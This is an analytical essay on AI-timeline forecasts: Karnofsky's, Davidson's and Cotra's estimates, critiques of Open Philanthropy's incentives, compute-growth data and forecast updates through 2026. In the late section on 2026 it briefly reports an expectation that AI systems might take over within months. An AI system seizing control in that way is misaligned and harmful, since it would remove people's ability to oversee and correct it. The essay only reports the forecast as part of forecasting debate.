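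His definition covered more than AGI. AI would count as transformative if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at about the cost of employing people. It would also count if it could do all the work of the scientists behind a technology that changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI-based surveillance or weapons that had that much effect would count too.

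Karnofsky gave 10% as a minimum and did not give a median. If the chance were exactly 10% in every 20-year period, the cumulative chance would take about 130 years to reach 50%. People who expected transformative AI in 2030 and people who expected it in the 22nd century could therefore both have agreed with him.

Karnofsky started with expert surveys but gave them little weight. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) had reviewed the evidence on timelines for Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky thought the most useful survey was one of leading AI researchers. Their median date for a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs was 2024, and the average was 2034. But he suspected they had answered without much thought. Their dates could be too early, because people who engage with such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology, or too late, because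 the researchers may have overlooked how fast the field was growing.

He relied more on Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and on Jacob Steinhardt. He had warned that these three friends were not a representative sample. For several months they had been writing a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and AI could not. Open Philanthropy invited them to its offices with three other early-career researchers, and the six kept refining the list. It didn't look especially long, many of the problems might turn out to share solutions, and none clearly needed a decade of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain.

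Recent progress supported the same conclusion. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had helped cut the best error rate in the ImageNet competition from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI. The combined views of the people writing the list implied a chance of at least 10%.

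So the figure came mainly from the judgement of six young researchers, half of them Karnofsky's friends. People willing to spend months listing the obstacles to human-level AI probably think the list is finite, so a much lower number from this group would have been surprising. Karnofsky told readers that the case depended on undocumented conversations and that he couldn't realistically hope to convince them. He also saw a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the exaggerated forecasts of AI's early decades, had it existed then.

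He also explained what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems or lower odds from his advisers. He didn't assign 10% to every speculative technology, and gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

### Why Davidson chose 2036

Davidson explained in a footnote that he used 2036 to make his result easier to compare with Karnofsky's statement. His 8% was slightly below Karnofsky's 10%. Some gap is expected, because AGI is a harder target than transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it, so its probability by the same year should be lower.

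Time had also passed. Suppose that in 2016 someone gave transformative AI exactly 10% over the next 20 years, with the same chance every year. At the end of 2020, with none in sight, the chance that person should give to the 16 years up to the end of 2036 is

1 − 0.9^(16/20) = 8.1%,

which is almost exactly Davidson's answer.

Karnofsky's 10% was a minimum, though, and he hadn't lowered it by 2021. In 2016 he had written that he couldn't identify a solid justification for going below it. Davidson's report gave such a justification, at least for someone who knows nothing about current AI systems. Even Davidson's lowest estimate was 1%, which matched the minimum that Karnofsky had been highly confident of.

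The footnote also shows that Davidson knew his chief executive's number while he was working out his own. That alone doesn't mean he aimed for it. But he also wrote that he sometimes constrained his inputs by judging what final probability would be reasonable, adjusting until the inputs and the result both seemed sensible, so a prior belief about the answer could openly enter the model. Davidson doesn't seem to have recorded what probability he considered reasonable before he began, so outsiders can't tell whether the work raised or lowered his estimate.

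### What Cotra and Karnofsky expected before 2020

There is slightly more evidence about what Cotra expected. She told Filan that the exercise had narrowed her range of dates, but that doesn't show whether her median moved. A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled footnotes in her report where she noted that advisers she respected had shorter timelines, apparently because of their views on horizon lengths. If the commenter is right, Cotra knew of arguments for earlier dates from people she trusted and still chose a later median.

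In her 2022 post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040. She attributed most of the change to further thought and discussion, and less to events in the world. Good arguments could have produced that change, but so could the opinions of the people around her. Either could also have produced whatever she believed in 2019.

Karnofsky's median from before 2020 is uncertain because he gave two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In a November 2021 post, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50% and described his view as largely based on Cotra's analysis. In December 2025, replying to Yudkowsky, he called that post the best public description of what he thought at the time, and broadly for several years before. Either early drafts of her report had influenced him, or he already expected transformative AI around the middle of the century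 and her report mainly gave him better reasons to.

Karnofsky treated these numbers as rough, and could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2060 at 25% or at 75%. For 2036 he could sympathise with 40 to 50%, but had trouble seeing how anyone could go below 10% or above 50%. He therefore didn't consider a short timeline unreasonable, though he didn't have one himself.

### What colleagues and advisers expected

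Yudkowsky published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on 20 December 2025. He had been telling people in private that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had timelines that were far too long, and he wanted to give those who knew better a chance to correct him.

The most reliable correction came from Toby Ord, the philosopher who ran the 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute. He and seven other staff each drew a curve without seeing anyone else's. His median was 2034, then 17 years away, which matched the group's middle value. The sample does not include Nick Bostrom, the institute's founder.

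Five of the eight medians fell between 2032 and 2035, at least 15 years before Cotra's. Ord's exercise answers Yudkowsky's complaint about Oxford well, but it is only indirect evidence about Open Philanthropy, a separate organisation with its own researchers.

William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, addressed the question more directly. He remembered a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading safety researchers began to argue that AGI might be only five years away. They expected a great deal from simply making models larger. DeepMind's Go-playing programs, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, had also frightened people. He wrote that many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people around the organisation generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's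 report.

Another commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* described a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or were its senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that if their views got out, others would conclude that AI was worth getting into, but not that it was dangerous. The commenter thought this secrecy significantly affected what Open Philanthropy believed and the signals it sent.

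### Where the grants were aimed

Open Philanthropy's grants also give some evidence of what its staff expected. One participant, who wrote as someone familiar with the staff's views, said that many of them had median timelines under 30 years and put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. The participant's impression was that most of the organisation's AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than those figures. Grants chosen on the assumption that AI was more than 30 years away would have been very different.

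But a funder can prioritize short timelines without thinking them likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within 15 years, and that a grant does five times as much good if it does. The early scenario contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the grant's expected value and the late one contributes 0.8, so 56% of the value comes from a scenario the funder considers unlikely. The participant acknowledged that many staff thought they had a better chance of making a difference if AI came early, so they would have paid extra attention to that possibility even if their median forecasts were late.

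A former researcher at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy gave a similar account in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. The researcher said the organisation's median had been about 30 years, but that this made little difference to its grants for technical research, because people nearly always prefer to act on the shorter timeline. The researcher considered it one of Open Philanthropy's greatest strengths between 2016 and 2020 that it put a lot of effort into the possibility of AGI within two decades, even though it had only weak arguments that there was a real chance of this. Almost everyone else at the time believed, or acted as if they believed, that AGI was a long way off.

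### How far to trust the recollections

Ord's numbers deserve the most weight because he read them off curves from 2017. MacAskill had recalled Ord's median as 15 years away, but the recorded figure was 17. This small error made Ord's forecast look slightly bolder than it was.

The others were mostly writing from memory, three years after ChatGPT. By then it was flattering to have expected AGI early, and people who have changed their minds often misremember what they used to think. Admissions that reflect badly on the speaker or the speaker's side are more credible. MacAskill said he had been wrong about timelines, and the former researcher conceded Yudkowsky's figure of 30 years even while defending Open Philanthropy.

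Nobody can check the story about the 2018 talk unless its hosts come forward. One reader wished that people would publish hashes of their secret beliefs, which are digital fingerprints that would let them prove later what they had written. The talk's hosts may also be the two researchers who, as MacAskill remembered, had argued for five-year timelines in 2017. If so, the two stories describe the same people and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

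The claim about funding is easier to test, since anyone could classify the grants. No one in the discussion did, and the participant said they were unsure how to measure it. The written evidence was Karnofsky's 2016 remark that the 10% estimate affected how highly he ranked AI risk. This supports the claim that short timelines affected the grants, but it can't show that they were the reason for most of the money.

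Another commenter said that advisers to Open Philanthropy had earned unusually high investment returns by betting that AI would progress faster than markets expected. Investments would be better evidence of what people expected than their memories, because people have a financial reason to bet on what they believe. But the commenter gave no names, amounts or dates.

This evidence makes it likely that some influential advisers had shorter timelines than Cotra's forecast of 2050, and fairly likely that many staff did too. The evidence is much less clear about what Cotra and Davidson believed.

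### Yudkowsky's charge that the dates were too late

Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy of the opposite bias, toward late dates that wouldn't shock its funders and friends. He blames the people who chose and sponsored Cotra's work more than Cotra herself. He recalls that the people at the top who disagreed with her mostly had longer timelines. That fits Karnofsky's published median of 2060, which was ten years later than hers.

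He said that to change his mind, someone would have to show that before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the danger had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Showing that it had tolerated dissent in discussions wouldn't count.

Yudkowsky compared Open Philanthropy's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 to a scene aboard a steamship that has struck an iceberg. A few passengers are starting to listen to the person shouting about lifeboats when a man in an expensive suit announces that, by his own expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within the week. He sounds concerned and reasonable, so the passengers stop hurrying. On this view, a modest forecast from a respected funder can do more harm than no forecast, because people treat it as the serious version of the warning.

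One piece of evidence supports his view that appearances affected decisions. A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed to Open Philanthropy's write-up of a grant to Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By this account, the funder could have justified anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and picked the lowest amount because of the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics had told the staff they would lose credibility by associating with the institute. This evidence concerns one controversial grantee and doesn't show that anyone changed a forecast date for the sake of appearances.

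MacAskill's account also fits the charge. If people around Open Philanthropy privately expected AGI sooner than its best-known report predicted, the wish to look respectable could explain the later published date. But the hosts of the 2018 talk reportedly kept quiet for fear of drawing more people into AI, and Cotra may have found her advisers' arguments for earlier dates unconvincing.

Yudkowsky thought the problem extended to the people Open Philanthropy paid. He wrote that researchers know "where their bread is buttered" and that funders select researchers whose views suit them. As an example, he cited superforecasters who had given AI only a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

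This example counted against his argument. Another participant checked the tournament's report and found that the superforecasters had given at least 5%. They had also been far more sceptical about AI progress than Open Philanthropy. In 2022 they predicted that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, whereas Cotra had publicly predicted $1 billion by 2025. People trying to please the funder would have made forecasts closer to its own.

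Yudkowsky answered that a cautious institution which likes to seem daring might quietly invite disagreement only from people with *longer* timelines. He gave the prizes in the Worldviews Contest as another example. In the same comment, he accepted that the superforecasters were somewhat more likely to have been honestly wrong than he had thought. His opponent replied that one could just as well argue that such an institution might want outsiders with more extreme views, to make its own look moderate.

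The exchange exposes a weakness in his theory. Very few results could count against it if both agreement with Open Philanthropy and disagreement in one direction are signs of pressure. His claim about the published date is easier to test, because it predicts that staff privately expected AGI sooner. Most of the testimony fits that prediction but doesn't establish the reason.

### The replies

Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Yudkowsky was roughly right about how the beliefs differed from his own but overstated it. At the time, Cotton-Barratt had seen the reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and to let others examine the reasoning. He granted that working at a big funder was "kinda" a confounding factor, but this mattered less to him than having anyone push the discussion forward at that level of detail. Yudkowsky replied that earnestness was no defence, since he too was earnest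 when he made mistakes.

One commenter thought Yudkowsky was too harsh about the timelines, despite agreeing with him about the danger and considering people who put the risk of ruin at only about 10% "biased beyond hope". The commenter argued that Cotra's report had moved readers in the right direction, because many people in effective altruism expected AI even later when it came out, and the report argued against putting much probability after 2100. Cotra moved further in that direction two years later, and the commenter asked whether an organisation that corrects itself within two years can be hopelessly broken.

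Yudkowsky also argued about the steamship story with the participant who had described the grants. He wrote that even if the man in the suit urged some preparation for an early sinking, whether that excused him depended on what would have happened without him. He thought that only ChatGPT had got people to take the danger seriously, and that money given out "just in case" tended to pay for papers that made things worse. The participant replied that for the story to match, the man in the suit would also have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink soon.

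Karnofsky, who had overseen the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, accepted in his reply that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the later evidence was. But he knew of very few people who had contradicted them with comparably specific forecasts that looked more correct. He said many had confidently expected AI later, and some who expected it sooner had been overconfident too. He credited Kokotajlo with being closer to the truth in one of their exchanges. He wrote that Yudkowsky had implied short timelines, but in vague statements that were hard to interpret.

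Karnofsky's main argument was that good decisions don't require good forecasts. A trader can decide well whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the risk without working out the full range of future prices. A 10 to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 had seemed to him plenty of reason to act urgently. He said he had spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years, and making sure it did those things.

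He also doubted that shorter timelines would have led to better grants. Many people who held them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and some wanted Open Philanthropy to give money away as fast as it could. He still thought that would have been a mistake, even if AGI turned out to be a year away.

Karnofsky was defending his own record, and no outsider can verify how he spent his planning time.

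## Have the forecasts proved too early or too late so far?

By late 2026, Cotra's median of 2050 looks too late, probably by ten years or more, and Karnofsky's 2060 looks too late by even more. Effective compute, the quantity that drives Cotra's model, has grown faster than she assumed, and she has moved her dates earlier twice. Davidson's 8% chance by 2036 is harder to judge because he meant it for someone who ignores what AI systems can do. None of these dates has arrived, so one can only check the inputs and the trends.

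### Cotra's revision in 2022

Cotra published *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* a few months before ChatGPT came out. She raised the chance of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, put the chance by 2030 at 15%, and moved her median to 2040. The change for 2036 tripled the odds, from about 0.18 to 1 to about 0.54 to 1. She was therefore treating what she had seen and worked out since 2020 as about three times as likely if TAI would arrive by 2036 as if it wouldn't.

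Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable AI might be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Now she thought the model might only need to automate most AI research. For example, if human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, AI developers that sped up the field tenfold would cut that to one year.

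The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. She had assumed that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills quickly, and that this would require training on long tasks. A model that writes code for AI experiments could manage without that ability. She therefore gave significant weight to a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her old short-horizon anchor.

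She also corrected an error in her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. It bought nearly ten times as much as she had assumed, a difference equivalent to a little over two years at her model's pace. Progress in deep learning had not stalled, and Carl Shulman and Davidson had persuaded her that research would speed up as investment grew.

She didn't list faster algorithmic progress among her reasons. A commenter asked what turned out to be the most important question about the post, which was whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested it doubled every year.

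Cotra wasn't sure how far to trust her own revision. A big change would make her earlier self look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to revise too little. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and for two years people had often told her that her timelines were too long and rarely that they were too short.

### How fast effective compute grew

In a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast using measurements by Epoch AI. He took the measurements from John Crox, who had used them in 2025 to update Davidson's 2023 model. The table shows how much each quantity grows in a year.

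| Yearly growth factor | Cotra's steady rates | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.41 | about 2.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | 1 (left out) | 1 to 1.5 |
| **Physical computation** | 1.87 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | about 3 |
| **Effective compute** | 2.4 | 10.7 to 15 |

Cotra's column turns the doubling and halving times in her model into yearly factors:

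1.41 × 1.32 × 1.3 = 2.4.

The measured ranges reflect different readings of Epoch's data. Alexander's review has physical computation growing 3.6 times a year and algorithms improving 3.0 times, for a total of 10.7 after rounding. Crox put physical computation at four to five times and the total at about 12. The range for the length of training runs is whatever growth the first two rows leave unexplained. (One sentence in the review says that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, but that is the measured growth of physical computation.)

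The 2.4 figure makes Cotra's forecast for the first five years look worse than it was. She expected spending to jump to $1 billion by 2025 and grow more slowly after that. Her inputs imply that the largest affordable training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 3.6 times a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP gives about 2 × 10²⁶, so her forecast of physical computation was roughly right and, if anything, slightly high.

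The superforecasters did far worse than Cotra. They had expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was 2.5 times that amount. GPT-4.5 cost 11 times what the superforecasters had expected for 2024, and already four times what they expected for 2030.

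Cotra's error up to 2025 was therefore almost entirely about algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would improve 1.3-fold a year, but the measured rate was 3.0-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of 65 in five years. Her median date depends largely on her medium-horizon anchor. At her rates, the largest affordable training run in 2025 fell short of that anchor by a factor of 13 million. At the measured rates, the gap was a factor of about 700,000, which growth of 10.7 times a year would close around 2031.

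That calculation assumes nothing slows down. The training run in 2031 would cost about $100 billion, and algorithms would have to keep improving well past the thousandfold limit that Cotra set for this anchor. With her limit, the date is about 2034.

### Why a study of image classifiers misled her

Cotra took her rate mainly from the ImageNet study, which retrained six later models to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The study found a halving time of 16 months, equivalent to a 1.7-fold improvement per year, which Cotra lowered to about 1.3-fold.

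Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error (on a logarithmic scale), and the rest was already in the study. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured pace can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while many were still available for the most advanced models.

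Part of the explanation may be that some improvements help more at larger scales. Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments that compared transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older network in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern is common, a study of a small image classifier would miss much of the gain from better algorithms in very large models.

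Cotra had told readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She also wrote that some people would reasonably adjust the rate in the other direction. They would have been right, although the evidence she cited could hardly have led them to 3.0.

The 3.0 figure is uncertain. The newsletter's author gives a best guess of about ten times a year once all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data and that "algorithmic progress" is a misnomer. But the conclusion about Cotra's forecast holds even at two times a year, because effective compute would still have grown about seven times a year, three times her steady rate.

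### What Crox changed in Davidson's model

Crox made two changes to Davidson's 2023 model, whose online version predicted that AI could automate the whole economy around 2040. He raised the yearly growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold. He also lowered the amount needed for full automation, because he thought the best systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

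That small percentage greatly lowers the estimate of compute needed for full automation. In Davidson's model, going from 1% automation to 100% takes about a million times as much effective compute. Crox put the best systems of 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. If they were already at 2.5% automation, full automation would need only about 2 × 10³², compared with 10³⁶ in the original model.

| | Full automation needs 10³⁶ FLOP | Full automation needs 2 × 10³² FLOP |
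|---|---|---|
| **Effective compute grows 2.5 times a year** | 2040 | 2032 |
| **Effective compute grows 12 times a year** | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Crox then worked through scenarios that gave dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030. Alexander reports 2030 as the result of putting Epoch's numbers into the model. But the measured growth alone moves the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from the 2.5%, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in data. With 1% instead, full automation would need two and a half times as much computation and would come some months later, so the exact percentage matters less than the decision to start from current systems.

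### Was Alexander too generous?

Alexander concluded that Cotra had got nearly everything right except one number. He credited her with seeing that progress would come from scale and that effective compute would measure it well. He thought the strange anchors had mattered little, because the highest and lowest cancelled out.

One published reply argued that this was too lenient toward her. When people multiply five rough guesses, each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. But this is true only if every guess has some connection to reality. The evolution anchor consists mostly of computation by nematode worms, and the critic saw no reason why this should be relevant to how humans became intelligent. If an economist gave a 10% chance that the return of Christ would end the economy, and another 10% that aliens would multiply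 it, the fact that these extremes cancel out would not be a good reason to trust the remaining 80%.

The same critic thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect a change in method that Cotra's trends would not capture. Since 2024, AI companies have trained "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Each new GPT had used about a hundred times as much training computation as the last, but GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4 and was still much better. Alexander acknowledged the change but considered it too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted.

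The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, gives the critic some support. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the index began to rise two to three times faster when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Some of Cotra's defenders answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, but Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis in which AI's costs stayed at around 3% of a human's as the tasks got longer. Reasoning models therefore seem to be a real source of progress that Cotra's model didn't include, though they came too late to explain why her growth rates were wrong from 2020.

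A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten review raised a different problem with Alexander's explanation, which blames one wrong number, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's 2022 post gave about five reasons for earlier dates, and none was simply a higher value for that rate. Her forecast could have moved by a decade even if the rate had stayed the same.

Alexander later shared another criticism, from David Schneider-Joseph, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that Cotra judged the efficiency of 2020's AI partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons reveal little about the algorithms of any particular year, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this. Filan had put a version of it to Cotra in 2021, and she answered that her distribution was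 wide enough to cover an error of ten years of progress in either direction. Ten years of progress is a factor of 14 at her rate of 1.3 times a year, but about 59,000 at 3.0 times a year, so her answer depended on the same rate that turned out to be wrong.

Marius Hobbhahn came closest to identifying the weakness in advance. He had two more years of data than Cotra and predicted faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that she used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and hardware prices. Her model gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, and using a range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on very early dates.

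### What Cotra and Davidson think now

Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In a podcast published in February 2026, she told Rob Wiblin that she expects AI to outperform the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. This is a different event from the jump in growth she forecast in 2020, but AI that capable would be much closer to it than any existing system is. She expects things to move very fast afterwards.

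She also makes short-range forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and these have missed in both directions. For 2025 she overestimated progress on most benchmarks but underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $17 billion when it reached about $30 billion. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully, or nearly fully, automate AI research by the end of the year. Her 2022 forecast had put TAI at about 10% by 2026 and 15% by 2030, which implied a chance of 1 to 2% a year over that period if TAI had not arrived by 2026. Full automation of AI research is at least as demanding as what she meant by TAI in 2022, so her estimate for a single year had risen about sevenfold.

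Some of the January forecasts looked outdated within weeks. METR rates a model by its time horizon, the time a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January, the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and Cotra expected 24 hours by December. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra raised her guess for December to over 100 hours. She kept her 10% probability for automated AI research in 2026 and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

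Time and the growth of computation push Davidson's 8% in opposite directions. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%, and it had not. But his lower assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, and GPT-4.5 passed that more than a decade early. A rerun would have to lean toward his higher assumption of $100 billion, which nearly doubled the result in the versions that count computation. Anyone who used the prior as he intended, and then looked at actual AI systems, should have moved well above 8% by now.

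In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) called the latest evidence a strong reason to expect AI research to be fully automated sooner. He was more cautious about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, because a shortage of computing power could still hold it back.

### AI and AI forecasts in late 2026

He was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks looking at internal data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) says that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of this to help from AI, and faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up.

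Cotra left this feedback out in 2020, and Davidson added it in 2023. But the measurement is rough, since different ways of analysing the benchmarks give a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim.

Forecast timelines were already getting shorter before the assessment. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. After the assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up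 this large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on her original report, has also shortened his timelines. In March he wrote that progress was near the fast end of what he had expected in 2021, at about the 90th percentile, and that timelines of one to four years fitted existing trends. By November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

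Others think people are overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that extra computation for experiments probably explains part of the speed-up. He also argued that the assessment covers only AI research, whereas people with longer timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step may need real-world data that nobody can collect quickly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

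### How 2050 could still turn out to be right

Erdil's forecast of 2040 matches Cotra's 2022 median and is only ten years earlier than her original one. It is also compatible with a median in the 2040s for TAI as she first defined it, because automating office work wouldn't by itself raise world growth to 20 or 30% a year, a level it hasn't come close to yet.

AI systems also remain much better at tidy tasks than at messy ones. In July 2026, Wiblin described a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs had put an AI system in charge. The system hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Nobody has a good measure of whether the gap between tidy and messy tasks is closing, and Wiblin considered this one of the most important open questions in forecasting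 AGI. He thought automated AI research was plausible by 2028 but that the whole process could still take until the mid-2030s.

Revenue is similarly ambiguous evidence. Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue would match the whole world's output in early 2028 if its growth trend continued, which it obviously can't. People who defend longer timelines point to internet companies, whose revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to about $800 billion, and then grew far more slowly. AI could follow the same path and become one of the world's largest industries without transforming economic growth.

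Governments could also slow AI down. A commenter under *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* noted that Cotra's forecasts assume nobody does so deliberately. Chip factories are expensive and easy to find, so governments could restrict them if frightened enough. A 20-year delay would make the 2050 forecast look accurate for reasons unrelated to its biological anchors or its assumptions about algorithms.

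The next date for checking these forecasts is the end of 2036, by which Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving. If it has arrived by then, someone who gave it 50% will have assigned about six times as much probability to the outcome as Davidson did. If it hasn't, Davidson will have assigned almost twice as much as that person. AGI's arrival by 2036 would therefore be much stronger evidence against his forecast than its absence would be in favour of it.

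## Do modest forecasts show that the models were not built to confirm short timelines?

The defence of Cotra and Davidson has three steps:

1. Someone who built a framework to confirm short timelines would have got short timelines out of it.
2. Cotra's median was about 2050 and Davidson's was after 2100, and neither is short.
3. So they probably didn't build their frameworks to confirm short timelines.

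If "short" means a median within 15 years, nobody can dispute step 2. Step 1 is weak because it depends on what the builder wanted to confirm. A median of 2050 would have disappointed a builder who wanted one in the 2030s but satisfied a builder who wanted a reason to worry about AI within twenty years.

Step 1 also leaves out how likely an honest model would be to give 2050. If an honest model would give that date just as rarely as a rigged one, the result tells us nothing about which kind of model we have. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting this result from an honest model divided by the chance of getting it from a rigged one.

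### The same result under two accusations

The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has data on how rigged AI forecasts turn out.

Cotra's report gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050 and, according to Astral Codex Ten, a 10% chance as early as 2031. Suppose an honest researcher had a 40% chance of getting a result like this, with a distant median but at least a 10% chance within 20 years. A researcher determined to get a median within 15 years would usually succeed, so their chance of getting a result like Cotra's might be only 8%. The honest researcher would then be five times as likely to produce this result. A reader who started out thinking there was a 20% chance of this kind of rigging (odds of 1 to 4) should now put the odds at 1 to 20, or just under 5%.

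The 8% may even be too high. Kokotajlo got a median of about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet by changing the inputs, so someone determined to rig the model could have done the same. But even the aggressive inputs Cotra published gave 2040, as *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* records.

Now suppose the builder had a different target. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and wrote that this view was important to giving AI risk such a high priority. A builder who wanted to protect that claim wouldn't have needed any particular median. If that builder had a 60% chance of getting a result like Cotra's, the result would be 1.5 times as likely from them as from an honest researcher. Seeing it should then raise a 20% suspicion of bias to 27%.

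Davidson's 8% by 2036 falls just short of Karnofsky's 10%, and extending the forecast to 20 years raises it only to about 9%. Someone determined to reach 10% would have adjusted an input, but 8% could be enough for someone who only wanted a number too large to dismiss. The two reports' figures for 2036, 8% and 18%, are therefore about what we'd expect if the models were built to produce a noticeable near-term probability, and they slightly favour that accusation.

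A reader can include both kinds of rigging in one calculation. The table starts with a 70% chance that Cotra's model was built honestly and a 15% chance of each kind of rigging.

| Hypothesis | Probability before seeing the result | Chance of a result like Cotra's | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 70% | 40% | 73% |
| Builder wanted a median within 15 years | 15% | 8% | 3% |
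| Builder wanted at least 10% within 20 years | 15% | 60% | 24% |

The 2050 median nearly rules out the accusation that Open Philanthropy wanted a date in the 2030s, but most of the probability that accusation loses goes to the other one, so total suspicion falls only from 30% to 27%. Quoting the median therefore does little to answer other critics.

### Inputs that drift

The same comparison is weaker evidence against unintentional bias. Suppose a researcher privately expects a median of 2035, but her inputs would give 2065 if she left them alone. If she rechecks the inputs that surprise her, and this moves the result halfway toward her expectation, she will publish a median of 2050.

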